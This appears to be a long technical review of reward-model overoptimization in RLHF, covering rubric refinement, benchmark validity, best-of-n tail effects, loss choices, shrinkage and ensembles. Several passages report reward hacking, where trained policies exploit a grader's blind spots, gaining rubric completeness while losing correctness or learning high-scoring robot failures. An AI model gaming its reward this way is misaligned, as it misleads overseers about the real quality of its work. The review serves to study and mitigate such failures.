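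Before training, the base policy won between 5 and 11 percent of comparisons in these domains. The rows for one good pair and one great pair support the theory most clearly. The great pair improved accuracy more than the good pair among high-reward responses and less among low-reward ones, and it led to a better policy in all three domains. On a second set of general prompts, however, its advantage was only 0.3 points.

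The other comparisons are harder to interpret. The table has no row for four good pairs, so part of the gain from four great pairs may come from extra rounds of refinement. Diverse responses raised the win rates again but slightly lowered accuracy among high-reward pairs, though with 1,000 prompts, a drop that small could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, so an accuracy below 50 percent does not mean that a rubric was worse than a coin toss. For example, a rubric that ties 40 percent of pairs and orders two thirds of the others correctly has an accuracy of 40 percent. Cutting ties to 26 percent would raise its accuracy to 49 percent, even if it still ordered two thirds of the untied pairs correctly. Fewer ties can help training, since tied responses provide no signal, but the published figures do not separate the effect of fewer ties from that of better judgments.

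Better rubrics also delayed overoptimization. In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on rubrics refined repeatedly on diverse responses declined only late in training.

Great responses were less useful for training a pairwise reward model. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 choose the better of two responses to each of 5,000 health prompts. Training the reward model on the base policy's own responses led to a win rate of 26.8 percent. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses instead lowered this to 22.4 percent, and using both sets raised it to 30.7 percent. But adding the Gemini pairs left the policy's score on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, almost unchanged at 0.303, compared with 0.351 for the best rubrics. They suspect that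 the reward model had learned superficial features that appeal to the judge. They acknowledge that other teams have successfully trained pairwise models on such data, using up to 20 million examples.

### What the same judge cannot reveal

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, labelled the preferences and judged the final answers. Zhang and colleagues used one model for all three tasks so that disagreements between annotator and judge would not obscure the effect of better rubrics. But the judge will also give higher ratings to a policy that learns to exploit GPT-4.1's preferences.

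Some of the same researchers later ran a more independent test in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics and compared the training grader with a panel of three leading models from different companies. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader on medical prompts, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

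Even with the stronger grader, the rubrics were incomplete. Models on the judging panel preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they judged without rubrics. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by about 1.1 points, but factual correctness had fallen by about 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9 percent was for being correct or avoiding unwanted content.

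These rubrics came from an existing collection and had not gone through Zhang and colleagues' refinement, so the result does not show that the earlier gains were illusory, but it does weaken HealthBench as independent evidence for them. A gold score should not share the blind spots of the proxy it tests, yet HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that 76 percent of the weight in its rubrics rewards including something.

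### Does benchmark accuracy predict the result?

Training a policy on each candidate reward model would show directly which one is best, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this "prohibitively expensive." Developers therefore rely on benchmarks, most of which measure how often a reward model prefers the better of a few responses.

Accuracy at picking the correct response from a small set is a good guide to how well a reward model performs in mild best-of-n. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can pick the correct response from four on most of its prompts. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with average performance when each model chose among 16 responses. But at n = 16 the divergence is only 1.8 nats and the winner typically comes from the top 6 percent, so this correlation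 is little evidence of how well the score predicts performance in best-of-1,000.

The benchmark was less informative about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models and found that those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model lineage than the policy or had been trained on a different range of prompts. They report the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide any later decline from overoptimization.

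*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) examines which responses a test should contain. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then used each in turn as the gold reward for the other nine. Accuracy on the original RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. The tests that best predicted PPO results compared high-ranking responses with middling ones, while those that best predicted best-of-n results compared middling responses with worse ones. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's more aggressive optimization, which fits the theory that accuracy among higher-ranking responses matters more as optimization increases.

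They also found that expected calibration error, a standard summary of miscalibration, was almost useless as a predictor, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. This is unsurprising for best-of-n, which depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, drew 1,024 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and plotted proxy and gold reward against the square root of the KL divergence. They measured overoptimization as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the gold curve. Across 14 reward models, scores on a test in the style of RewardBench explained about 3 percent of the variance in this measure. That test paired human solutions with much longer wrong answers from an unaligned GPT-4, so a model could succeed by preferring short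 answers. Tests with several wrong answers from different models, and correct answers in a similar style, explained up to 94 percent of the variance.

A test can predict overoptimization better than it predicts the final policy's quality. Kim and colleagues found that one test explained nearly 90 percent of the variance in overoptimization but only 74 percent of the variance in PPO results, for which another test explained 83 percent. These rankings of tests are rough because they rest on only 14 reward models.

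### Why pairwise accuracy loses its value as n grows

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies tasks where every answer is either correct or incorrect. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. Drawing two answers instead of one helps if pairwise accuracy, the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one, is above one half. With many draws, the outcome depends on whether the upper tail of the scores extends further for correct answers or for incorrect ones.

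Suppose scores follow bell curves with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and incorrect answers. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls. The highest incorrect score catches up at roughly

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

In two hypothetical reward models, correct answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average 1 point higher than incorrect answers' scores. In the first, incorrect answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, so pairwise accuracy is 74 percent and n* is about 270,000. In the second, that standard deviation is 1.4, which reduces n* to 23 but lowers pairwise accuracy only to 72 percent, so the two models would be hard to distinguish on a benchmark. The formula for n* is a leading-order approximation that ignores how common correct answers are, so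 it gives the scale of the turning point rather than the exact best n.

Real reward models can have this pattern. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. For some pairs, accuracy fell as n increased.

### Testing the responses that an optimizer selects

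A developer can measure a proxy's accuracy where it matters by testing it on the responses it scores highest. For example, the developer draws 100 responses per prompt, keeps the ten with the highest proxy scores, and has trusted judges compare pairs of them. The proxy's accuracy among these responses is the share of pairs it orders correctly. Ties need a separate count, because giving two responses the same score is a different problem from scoring the worse one higher. Ranking accuracy alone isn't enough, because the proxy could order all ten responses correctly even if they were all bad.

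The developer therefore also needs to measure the average gold reward at each score level on responses from the optimized policy. Comparing these averages before and after training shows whether the policy has learned to produce responses that the reward model overrates, such as the programs in the earlier example that only look right.

Plotting proxy and gold reward against n shows where further search stops helping. Kim and colleagues needed more than 500,000 scores per reward model for their curves, but reward model scores cost much less than human ratings. If a developer puts 1,000 responses to a prompt in random order and applies best-of-n to the first n, it returns only seven or eight different responses, on average, as n goes from 1 to 1,000. Rating those responses gives the whole gold curve for that prompt, so 200 prompts need about 1,500 human ratings instead of 200,000.

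A similar plot works during reinforcement learning. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded responses to a fixed set of prompts every 20 training steps, once with the judge used for training and once with a stronger judge from another model family. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so it was affordable for these periodic checks but not for grading every training response.

*Test-Time Personalization* (2026) gives a formula that may let developers predict part of the best-of-n curve from a few properties of a reward model, measured on validation data. Across 15 combinations of task and reward model, the formula's predictions differed from the observed results by 2.9 percent on average. The test stopped at 30 draws, and the formula's scale came from the curve for perfect selection, so the test is not evidence about the far tail.

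### Failures that score well

A problem can grow unnoticed even while the gold curve rises, as *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed with robots. The robot had to open the middle of several drawers, and a reward model called Robometer scored camera images of each attempt. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time, but it outscored a failure in which the robot opened the wrong drawer only 54 percent of the time. The overall figure was high because only about one failure in six was of this kind, and most of the others made little progress and got low scores.

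Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2 percent, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points, from 14.1 percent. Training on the simulator's true completion signal raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement in both cases. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 24 percent after Robometer training.

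The exponential tilt explains why both outcomes grew. When optimization is weak, the rate at which a kind of outcome c gains probability is

d log p(c) / d(1/β) = (average score of c) − (average score of all attempts)

Wrong-drawer failures scored 0.61 on average and successes 0.64, while the average for all attempts was 0.32. Both therefore became more likely at the expense of low-scoring failures, and this did not require the reward model to score the wrong drawer above the right one. Under strong optimization, the success rate can fall if wrong-drawer failures make up most of the very highest-scoring attempts.

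Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that a developer can run before training. The developer collects attempts from the initial policy, labels a known kind of failure, and compares the average score of those failures with the average score of the attempts they could replace. On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt. In a second task, the robot stacked one of two cubes, so stacking the wrong cube mainly replaced stacking the right one. In one arrangement, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55, and training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20 to 69 percent. In two other arrangements, the check predicted no increase, and wrong stacks disappeared.

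The predictions were right in all nine studies, and seven of the predictions were made before training. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Luo and colleagues also used it to confirm a repair before training. They rendered the images again with every object not named in the instruction back in its original place, so that moving the wrong drawer earned no reward. Wrong-drawer failures then scored below average, and training no longer made them significantly more common.

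The nine studies cover only two tasks and mostly one reward model, but the tilt formula applies equally to text. A developer could label base-policy responses that invent a citation and compare their average proxy score with that of other responses to the same prompts. For best-of-n with a large n, the developer should instead compare the highest scores of each kind. Developers can only label failures they have thought of, so they also need to read the responses that the optimizer selects.

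## Would a different loss or different training data help?

Changing the loss alone brings small or uncertain gains. A loss that raises the scores of excellent responses to the correct level also makes high scores less reliable. Labelling the responses an optimizer finds addresses the reward model's errors more directly, but there is little evidence on how much repeated rounds of labelling can help.

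### Ratings and pairs from the same responses

Most comparisons of squared-error and pairwise training use different data for each. Wang and colleagues avoided this by having annotators rate two responses to each prompt and then say which was better, and by how much. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each kind of label and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench.

| Training | RewardBench score |
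|---|---|
| Squared error on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Squared error on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Pairwise, using only which response won | 91.5 |
| Pairwise, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Squared error on helpfulness, then weighted pairwise | 93.7 |
| Weighted pairwise, then squared error on helpfulness | 92.2 |

The weighted version multiplies each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strongly annotators preferred the winner. Its RewardBench score came within 0.3 points of the score for squared error. The team reported each method's highest-scoring checkpoint on that benchmark, so a gap this small is little evidence that either loss is better.

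The benefit of adding pairwise training seems to come from the new labels. Wang and colleagues fitted a model to helpfulness ratings, then trained it further on pairs of responses. When the pairs were derived from the same ratings, the model scored 92.9, no better than before. It scored 93.7 when they came from the annotators' direct comparisons.

Squared error had a much clearer advantage in smaller models. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters on the same two sets of labels. Squared error beat pairwise training for 37 of them, with an average score of 75.6 against 62.6. They suggest that the gap narrows for stronger base models, which would fit the near-tie at 70 billion parameters. Their figures support this only weakly, since the gap was 10 points for Qwen2.5-7B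 but 16 for Gemma-2-9B, which had the highest squared-error score.

Unstable training may explain much of the difference. Ahrabian and colleagues saw far more overfitting and instability with the pairwise loss, and some of their pairwise models failed on easy material. For example, Falcon3-10B chose the better chat response 53 percent of the time after pairwise training, barely above chance, and 96 percent after squared-error training. The study is good evidence that squared error is easier to use with a small dataset and a small model, but weaker evidence of what models can learn from comparisons when training goes well.

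Neither study optimized a policy against two matched reward models. Wang and colleagues came closest when they ran PPO against their best hybrid model and against an older 70B model fitted to ratings. The policy's win rate on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, started at 55.7 percent. It rose to 58.6 percent with the hybrid and fell to 49.3 percent with the older model. But the older model was also built on a weaker base model and had a much lower RewardBench score, and the policy trained against it got one round of PPO instead of two, so the loss may have had nothing to do with the result.

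### What each kind of label reveals about the best responses

Ratings measure how good a response is only up to the top mark. Comparisons can also distinguish between responses with the same rating, because an annotator who gives two responses a 4 may still prefer one of them. In Wang and colleagues' data, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

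However, comparisons between two excellent responses are rare unless someone seeks them out. If both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the base policy, the chance that both are in its top 10% is one in 100, and the chance that both are in its top 1% is one in 10,000. A dataset of 6,766 pairs would contain about 68 pairs with both responses in the top 10%, and probably none or one with both in the top 1%. The same dataset would contain about 135 individual ratings of responses in the top 1%.

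Once a response is clearly better than an ordinary one, comparing the two reveals little about how much better it is. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score gap of 5 already gives the better response a 99.3 percent chance of winning. At that gap, the gradient from another win is less than a seventieth of what it is at a gap of zero, so the data hardly distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 10.

Pairwise training can inflate the scores of rare responses. If a recognizable kind of response beats its opponents 80 percent of the time and appears in five comparisons, it has about a one-in-three chance of winning all five. When it does, the loss keeps falling however high its score rises. Squared error would instead settle on the average of its ratings. In practice, weight penalties and early stopping limit the score, and Wang and colleagues trained their pairwise models for only one pass over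 the data because longer training overfitted. Even so, their best hybrid gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7, although it started from a model fitted to ratings between 0 and 4.

Missing information also compresses the scores of a model trained on pairwise comparisons. For example, two responses might look identical to the model even though one is 3 points better than a given opponent and the other is exactly as good. The first beats the opponent 95 percent of the time and the second 50 percent, which averages to 73 percent. A 73 percent win rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.98, which is even less than the average true gap of 1.5.

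### Training on both kinds of label

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) jointly trained two heads on one network. One head learns from pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the other learns to predict several attribute ratings with a squared-error loss. Both losses adjust the shared features.

Joint training with pairwise data helped the rating head most. With Mistral-7B as the base model, 40,000 pairs and the HelpSteer2 ratings, the rating head's RewardBench score rose from 66.0 to 79.9. The 66.0 baseline is somewhat suspect, since Ahrabian and colleagues got 77.6 from the same base model and ratings without any pairwise training. They used validation data to choose the weights for combining the attributes, whereas Zhang and colleagues used a plain average, which raises the score for verbosity, for their joint model's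 rating head.

This study tracked gold reward as optimization increased, which the two studies of matched data did not. It started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy, applied PPO and best-of-n with up to 405 draws, and measured gold reward with a separate 7B preference model. On prompts like those in the training data, gold reward rose and then fell under PPO against an ordinary pairwise model, but rose throughout against the jointly trained model. The pairwise head alone did about as well as the average of both heads, which suggests that the ratings had improved the shared features.

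Training the two models separately and averaging their scores worked less well. On unfamiliar prompts, the averaged scores produced a steady rise in gold reward under PPO, but did worse than the pairwise model alone under best-of-n. The size of the benefit also depended on the base model. With Mistral-7B reward models, even the ordinary pairwise model showed no clear overoptimization on unfamiliar prompts, though the joint model still did better. The published optimization results support adding ratings to pairs, but they include no model trained on ratings alone, so they don't show how well squared error works by itself.

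Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the average attribute score is at least

c · (pairwise score) − ε

for constants c and ε. They take this to mean that a high pairwise score ensures respectable quality on the individual attributes. But the bound links two predictions, and a response that both heads overrate satisfies it perfectly well. Their other main theorem says that joint training lowers mean squared error, which, as the rare-flaw examples showed, need not protect the tail.

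### The price of undoing compression

Stretching the scores would correct the low scores that squared error gives excellent responses, but it would also make high scores overstate quality. In the earlier example, the reward model has an R² of 0.5, true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and a response with a true quality of +3 scores +1.5 on average. Doubling every score raises that average to +3. But the responses that now score +3 are the ones that scored +1.5 before, and their true quality still averages +1.5.

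| Scores multiplied by | Average score of a response worth +3 | Average worth of a response scored +3 | Share scored +3 or higher | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1 in 90,000 | 0.50 |
| 1.41 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1 in 740 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1 in 59 | 1.00 |

In the middle row, scores have the same spread as true quality, so the right number of responses score above +3, but many of them have a true quality below that. In the bottom row, nearly 13 times as many responses score above +3 as have a true quality above +3, and the mean squared error is no lower than if every response were given the average score.

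Stretching all scores uniformly, like compressing them, doesn't affect best-of-n, and a developer can offset it by adjusting β. A correction does harm when a developer treats the scores as measures of quality, or when the correction stretches the scores of some kinds of response more than others and so favours those the model has least information about.

### Balanced MSE

A correction for rare labels can produce exactly this doubling. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression*, start from the observation that squared error learns what is likely given how common each label was in training. They want predictions that suit a world where all labels are equally common. They assume that cases with a given label look the same in both worlds, and Bayes' rule then gives

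p_train(y | x) ∝ p_bal(y | x) · p_train(y)

where p_train(y) is the frequency of label y in training and p_bal(y | x) is the probability of y in the balanced world. The network's output ŷ serves as the centre of a bell curve for p_bal, with variance σ². Converting this curve to the training world and taking the negative logarithm of the observed label's probability gives, up to a constant, the loss

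(y − ŷ)²/(2σ²) + log ∫ N(y′; ŷ, σ²) · p_train(y′) dy′

where N(y′; ŷ, σ²) is the height of the bell curve at y′. The first term is ordinary squared error. The second is large when ŷ lies among common labels, so it pushes predictions away from them. If all labels are equally common in training, it is constant and the loss reduces to squared error.

The effect is easy to calculate when the training labels follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The integral is then a bell curve in ŷ with variance 1 + σ², and the loss becomes

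(y − ŷ)²/(2σ²) − ŷ²/(2(1 + σ²))

plus a constant. Setting the average slope to zero gives ŷ = (1 + σ²) · E[y | x]. If the features amount to the true label plus noise of variance σ², R² is 1/(1 + σ²), so Balanced MSE divides the conditional mean by R². At an R² of 0.5 it doubles every prediction.

Results on photographs show the same trade-off. Ren and colleagues predicted people's ages from pictures in which children and the elderly were rare. The table gives the average error in years for the version of Balanced MSE that did best overall.

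| | Squared error | Balanced MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Common ages | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| Less common ages | 15.9 | 12.7 |
| Rare ages | 32.8 | 28.1 |
| All ages, weighted equally | 13.9 | 12.7 |
| All test photographs | 8.06 | 8.12 |

The new loss function reduced the error in predicted age by several years for rare ages but increased it slightly for common ones. Its predictions were very slightly worse overall on photographs with the original mix of ages. The correction for wealth predictions from satellite images had a similar drawback.

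Best-of-n and the ideal KL-regularized policy select responses by score and leave the mix of responses at each score unchanged. The base policy's frequencies therefore remain the right ones for interpreting a score, even though optimization makes excellent responses common, as they are in the balanced world.

Balanced MSE makes more sense when the responses come from a new source, for instance when a reward model trained on a weak model's answers has to score a much stronger model's. Even then, the developer should replace the score frequencies in the training data with the stronger model's, rather than with equal ones. The method also assumes that excellent answers from both models look alike, which may be false.

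### Learning only the order of ratings

A developer can also use ratings without treating them as quantities. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) do this for robots in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. At each training step, they take one recorded movement from each rating class, such as "bad" (0), "neutral" (1) and "good" (2), and score them with the reward model. They then rank the movements by score and minimize the mean squared difference between the movements' ranks and their classes. If movements from classes 1, 2 and 0 get ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3.

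Ordinary ranks jump when two scores swap order and are constant otherwise, so they provide no useful gradient for gradient descent. The method therefore uses "soft" ranks that change smoothly with the scores.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that when raters make no mistakes and the model can represent the true reward, a reward function minimizes the loss if and only if it correctly orders every pair of movements with different ratings. The loss doesn't pull movements with the same rating towards a common score, but it doesn't train the model to order them either. On a fixed rating scale, the best movements within the top rating therefore remain as hard to separate as before.

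The method eases the problem of the top mark by extending the scale. It adds a new class when a movement's return falls outside the current range, and it can merge the lower classes once fine distinctions between poor movements are no longer useful. For language models, raters could likewise add a 5 when responses start to become too good for a 4.

Because the ranking loss draws one example from every class, a rare top class has as much influence as a common one, and rater errors do more harm. Suppose 1 percent of responses deserve the top mark and raters also give it by mistake to 2 percent of the rest. About two thirds of the responses in the top class then don't belong there. Squared error would average these mistakes with the lower ratings of similar responses, but the ranking loss uses a top-class example at every step, whether or not it deserves the mark.

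Simulations on six robot-control tasks compared the ranking loss with an earlier rating-based method, which sorts returns into fixed bins, and with three methods that learn from pairs. Policies trained on the ranking loss learned significantly faster than all the alternatives in three tasks and ended with higher returns in four. The ranking method also beat the earlier rating-based one in a study with eight people, who chose to use between 4 and 12 classes. None of the alternatives fitted ratings by ordinary squared error, so the experiments don't show that ranks are better than values.

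### Predicting a distribution or a quantile

A reward model can predict the probability of each rating instead of a single number. This distinguishes a response that is sure to get a 2 from one that is equally likely to get a 0 or a 4. But the average of the predicted distribution is still the conditional mean, so scores calculated from it are as compressed as before. The distribution is useful for deciding which responses people should check, although a wide one may reflect disagreement among raters rather than doubt about quality that another look could settle.

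Quantile regression instead predicts a chosen quantile of the distribution. For quantile τ, the loss is τ times the size of the error when the prediction is too low and 1 − τ times the size of the error when it is too high. At τ = 0.9, the loss for an underestimate is nine times the loss for an overestimate of the same size.

In the earlier example of ten responses that look alike, six got a 4 and four got a 1, so the mean is 2.8 and the 90th percentile is 4. An optimizer that used the 90th percentile would choose such a response over one certain to deserve 3.5, and lose 0.7 points on average. A high quantile thus removes some underrating by rewarding uncertainty. A low quantile does the reverse, so it belongs with the methods that penalize uncertain scores.

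### Log loss

Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that squared error gives rare events too much weight. They recommend log loss, which for a rating y and a prediction f, both between 0 and 1, is

−y · log f − (1 − y) · log(1 − f)

With unlimited data, this loss is also minimized by predicting the conditional mean, so it does not remove compression. The two losses differ in how they handle limited data.

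If we choose the option with the highest prediction in each situation, our regret is at most the absolute error on the best option plus the absolute error on the chosen one. Average absolute error is never larger than root-mean-square error and can be much smaller when a few errors are large. A loss that keeps absolute error low therefore gives a tighter guarantee on regret.

One of their constructions shows how squared error can favour the wrong function. The learner has n = 100 training examples. A common situation makes up 99 percent of cases and always has the label 0.995. A rare one makes up the other 1 percent and has the label 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must choose between a function that predicts the true averages (0.995 and 0.5) and a wrong one that predicts 0.962 and 0.

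Suppose the rare situation comes up once, with the label 0, which happens about 18 percent of the time. The wrong function's squared error is 0.25 lower on that example and only 0.11 higher in total on the other 99, so squared error selects it. Its log loss is 0.69 lower on that example but 2.3 higher on the others, so log loss selects the true function. Log loss penalizes small errors near the top of the scale much more heavily than squared error does.

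This strictness gives log loss its advantage when the best achievable value is close to the maximum of 1. Ayoub and colleagues bound regret by a term of order √((1 − v*)/n) plus a term of order 1/n, where v* is the average value of the best policy and n is the number of examples. When v* is nearly 1, the first term nearly vanishes and the bound shrinks like 1/n. They also show that squared error can leave an average absolute error of order 1/√n in such problems.

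In this theory, squared error gives too much weight to rare situations, which correspond to prompts and stay rare after training. Reward models, however, fail on rare responses. An optimizer for a language model makes those responses common, so giving them extra weight could help. The bound also grows with the number of available options. The team's experiment had three options, but free-form text has so many that the bound guarantees nothing.

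In the experiment, the learner had to keep a simulated pole upright. With a simple set of features, policies trained with log loss dropped the pole less often than those trained with squared error. With a richer set, the two performed similarly, although log loss learned faster. For reward models, log loss seems worth trying on prompts where many responses earn the top mark, but these results don't show that it would prevent overoptimization.

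### Labelling what the optimizer finds

New labels can correct a reward model in regions its old data didn't cover. In the earlier example, true quality was L − 0.2·L², which peaked when length L was 2.5 standard deviations above average. The fitted line had a slope of 1, so it continued to give longer responses higher scores past that peak.

Suppose optimization has moved the average length to 3, with the same spread as before, and people rate a sample of the new responses. A line fitted to these ratings has a slope of −0.2, so the retrained model gives shorter responses higher scores. The next round of optimization then moves the average length back towards the peak.

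The developer has to be careful about mixing old and new data, because if half of the ratings come from each policy, the fitted slope is 0.4 and the model still scores longer responses higher. A more flexible model could use both halves to learn the whole curve. The new responses are especially useful for this because at least half of them lie beyond the peak, where the base policy's responses are rare.

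Kharyal and colleagues label the current policy's behaviour throughout training in their simulated tasks, asking for ratings often at first and less often later. They choose which attempts to rate from the 50 most recent, taking some with high predicted returns and some with lower ones. This mixture can catch both behaviour that the model scores too high and good behaviour that it scores too low. But in two of three tasks, the method did about as well without this schedule and selection.

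### How much should repeated rounds help?

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit of retraining. One round over a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, gives a gold reward of d·(a − b·log d). If a developer divides the same distance into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each, every round contributes (d/k)·(a − b·log(d/k)). The total is

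d·(a − b·log d) + b·d·log k

so k rounds add b·d·log k. At the distance where a single round peaks, the gold reward is b·d. Two rounds would therefore raise it by 69 percent and four rounds by 139 percent. The prediction has to fail for very large k, because the formula does not hold over very short distances.

It also assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Under these assumptions, a developer who ran each round to its own peak would gain as much in every later round as in the first, even though there is a limit to how good a response to a given prompt can be.

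Later experiments support the predicted direction but not this constancy. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the cycle of labelling, retraining and optimizing on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated feedback. Overoptimization tended to decrease with each round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but the gains in quality also shrank.

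The starting point of each round also mattered. Restarting from the base policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies started from other points often failed to recover from overoptimization in an early round. Gao and colleagues' formula describes rounds that each continue from the last, so restarting does not test it directly. But the failures to recover are evidence against treating the rounds as independent, equally productive steps.

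In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn, as part of a hypothesis, that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots. This could happen, for example, if raters prefer confident answers whether or not they are right. Each new round of labels would repeat the preference, and the retrained model would learn it again. Retraining only corrects the reward model's errors in predicting the labels, so errors in the labels themselves remain. Experiments that take their labels from the gold reward cannot detect this problem, because their labels are right by definition.

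## Can the optimizer be made to allow for reward errors?

An optimizer can avoid some reward errors if it has an estimate of how uncertain each score is. Suppose one response scores 2.0 with a standard error of 0.3, and another scores 2.4 with a standard error of 1.0. If the optimizer subtracts one standard error from each, the scores become 1.7 and 1.4, and it picks the first response instead of the second. But the standard errors are themselves estimates, and they tend to be least accurate for responses unlike the training data. An optimizer that avoids such responses also gives up the good ones among them.

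### Shrinking each score by its own uncertainty

Shrinkage also reverses this choice. If true quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the scores shrink to 1.8 and 1.2, the average true qualities of responses with the original scores and errors. Choosing the highest shrunken score gives the best result on average, provided the assumed distribution of quality is right.

The usual formula shrinks an exceptional score by the same proportion as an ordinary one with the same error. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, written at Meta for online experiments, proposes a formula that shrinks extreme estimates less. It multiplies an estimate z with error variance σ² by

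v / (v + σ²), where v = (z² + τ)/4

and τ is the variance of true effects, estimated from past experiments. The table compares the two formulas when σ² and τ are both 1.

| Raw estimate | Usual shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.6 |

The Meta team tested both on 167 experiments that the company had repeated on new samples. Compared with raw estimates, the usual formula cut the average gap between the estimate and the repeat result by 12 percent, and the hybrid cut it by 21 percent. The usual formula shrank the largest effects too much, which the team attributes to heavy tails in the true effects.

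The hybrid formula corrects the highest scores least, but a reward model may need those scores corrected most, because they are the least trustworthy if errors are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example with 1,000 draws, the winner scores 4.58 and is worth 2.29, but the formula estimates its value at 3.9. The formula suits online experiments because their errors come from random sampling and so roughly follow a bell curve of known size.

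Shrinkage corrects for noise in the scores, but it should not correct for missing information, which the conditional mean already accounts for. If 2.0 and 2.4 were true conditional means, and the standard errors only described how much quality varies among similar-looking responses, picking the response with the mean of 2.0 would lose 0.4 points on average.

### Choosing the size of a penalty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty by imagining an adversary. The reward model supplies a distribution of possible rewards for each response. The adversary may replace it with a worse distribution, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The response's score is then the lowest total of average reward and payment that the adversary can reach:

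−β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

For a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2β). The value approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest possible reward as β shrinks to zero. In the opening example, the penalty reverses the choice if β is below about 1.14.

The derivation does not settle how cautious to be. Hahami and colleagues use the same β as in the policy's KL penalty, but acknowledge that this is a simplification and the two could differ. They give a second derivation, without an adversary, in which the sign flips, so uncertain responses gain σ²/(2β). The theory therefore supports a penalty only if the developer has already decided to guard against the worst case.

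The bell-curve formula can also lower a score too much. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a 3 and the other two give it a 0. The mean is 2.4 and the variance is 1.44, so at β = 0.25 the bell-curve formula gives −0.48, which is lower than any of the ten scores. The exact formula gives 0.40. The variance estimate is also unreliable when there are few models. Hahami and colleagues calculate that an estimate from five models has a relative error of about 71 percent.

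### Ensembles and their shared errors

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same responses. In 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested three ways to combine the scores of five models: take the mean, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. All five models had trained on the same preference data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the output head and the order of the examples.

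At 12,500 draws, the ensembles had about 30 percent more gold reward than single models. With a quarter of the training labels flipped, the advantage grew to about 75 percent. The lowest-score and variance rules showed no overoptimization in best-of-n, but the mean did when labels were flipped. Part of the advantage arises because the single models' gold reward fell at large n, which a smaller n would also have avoided.

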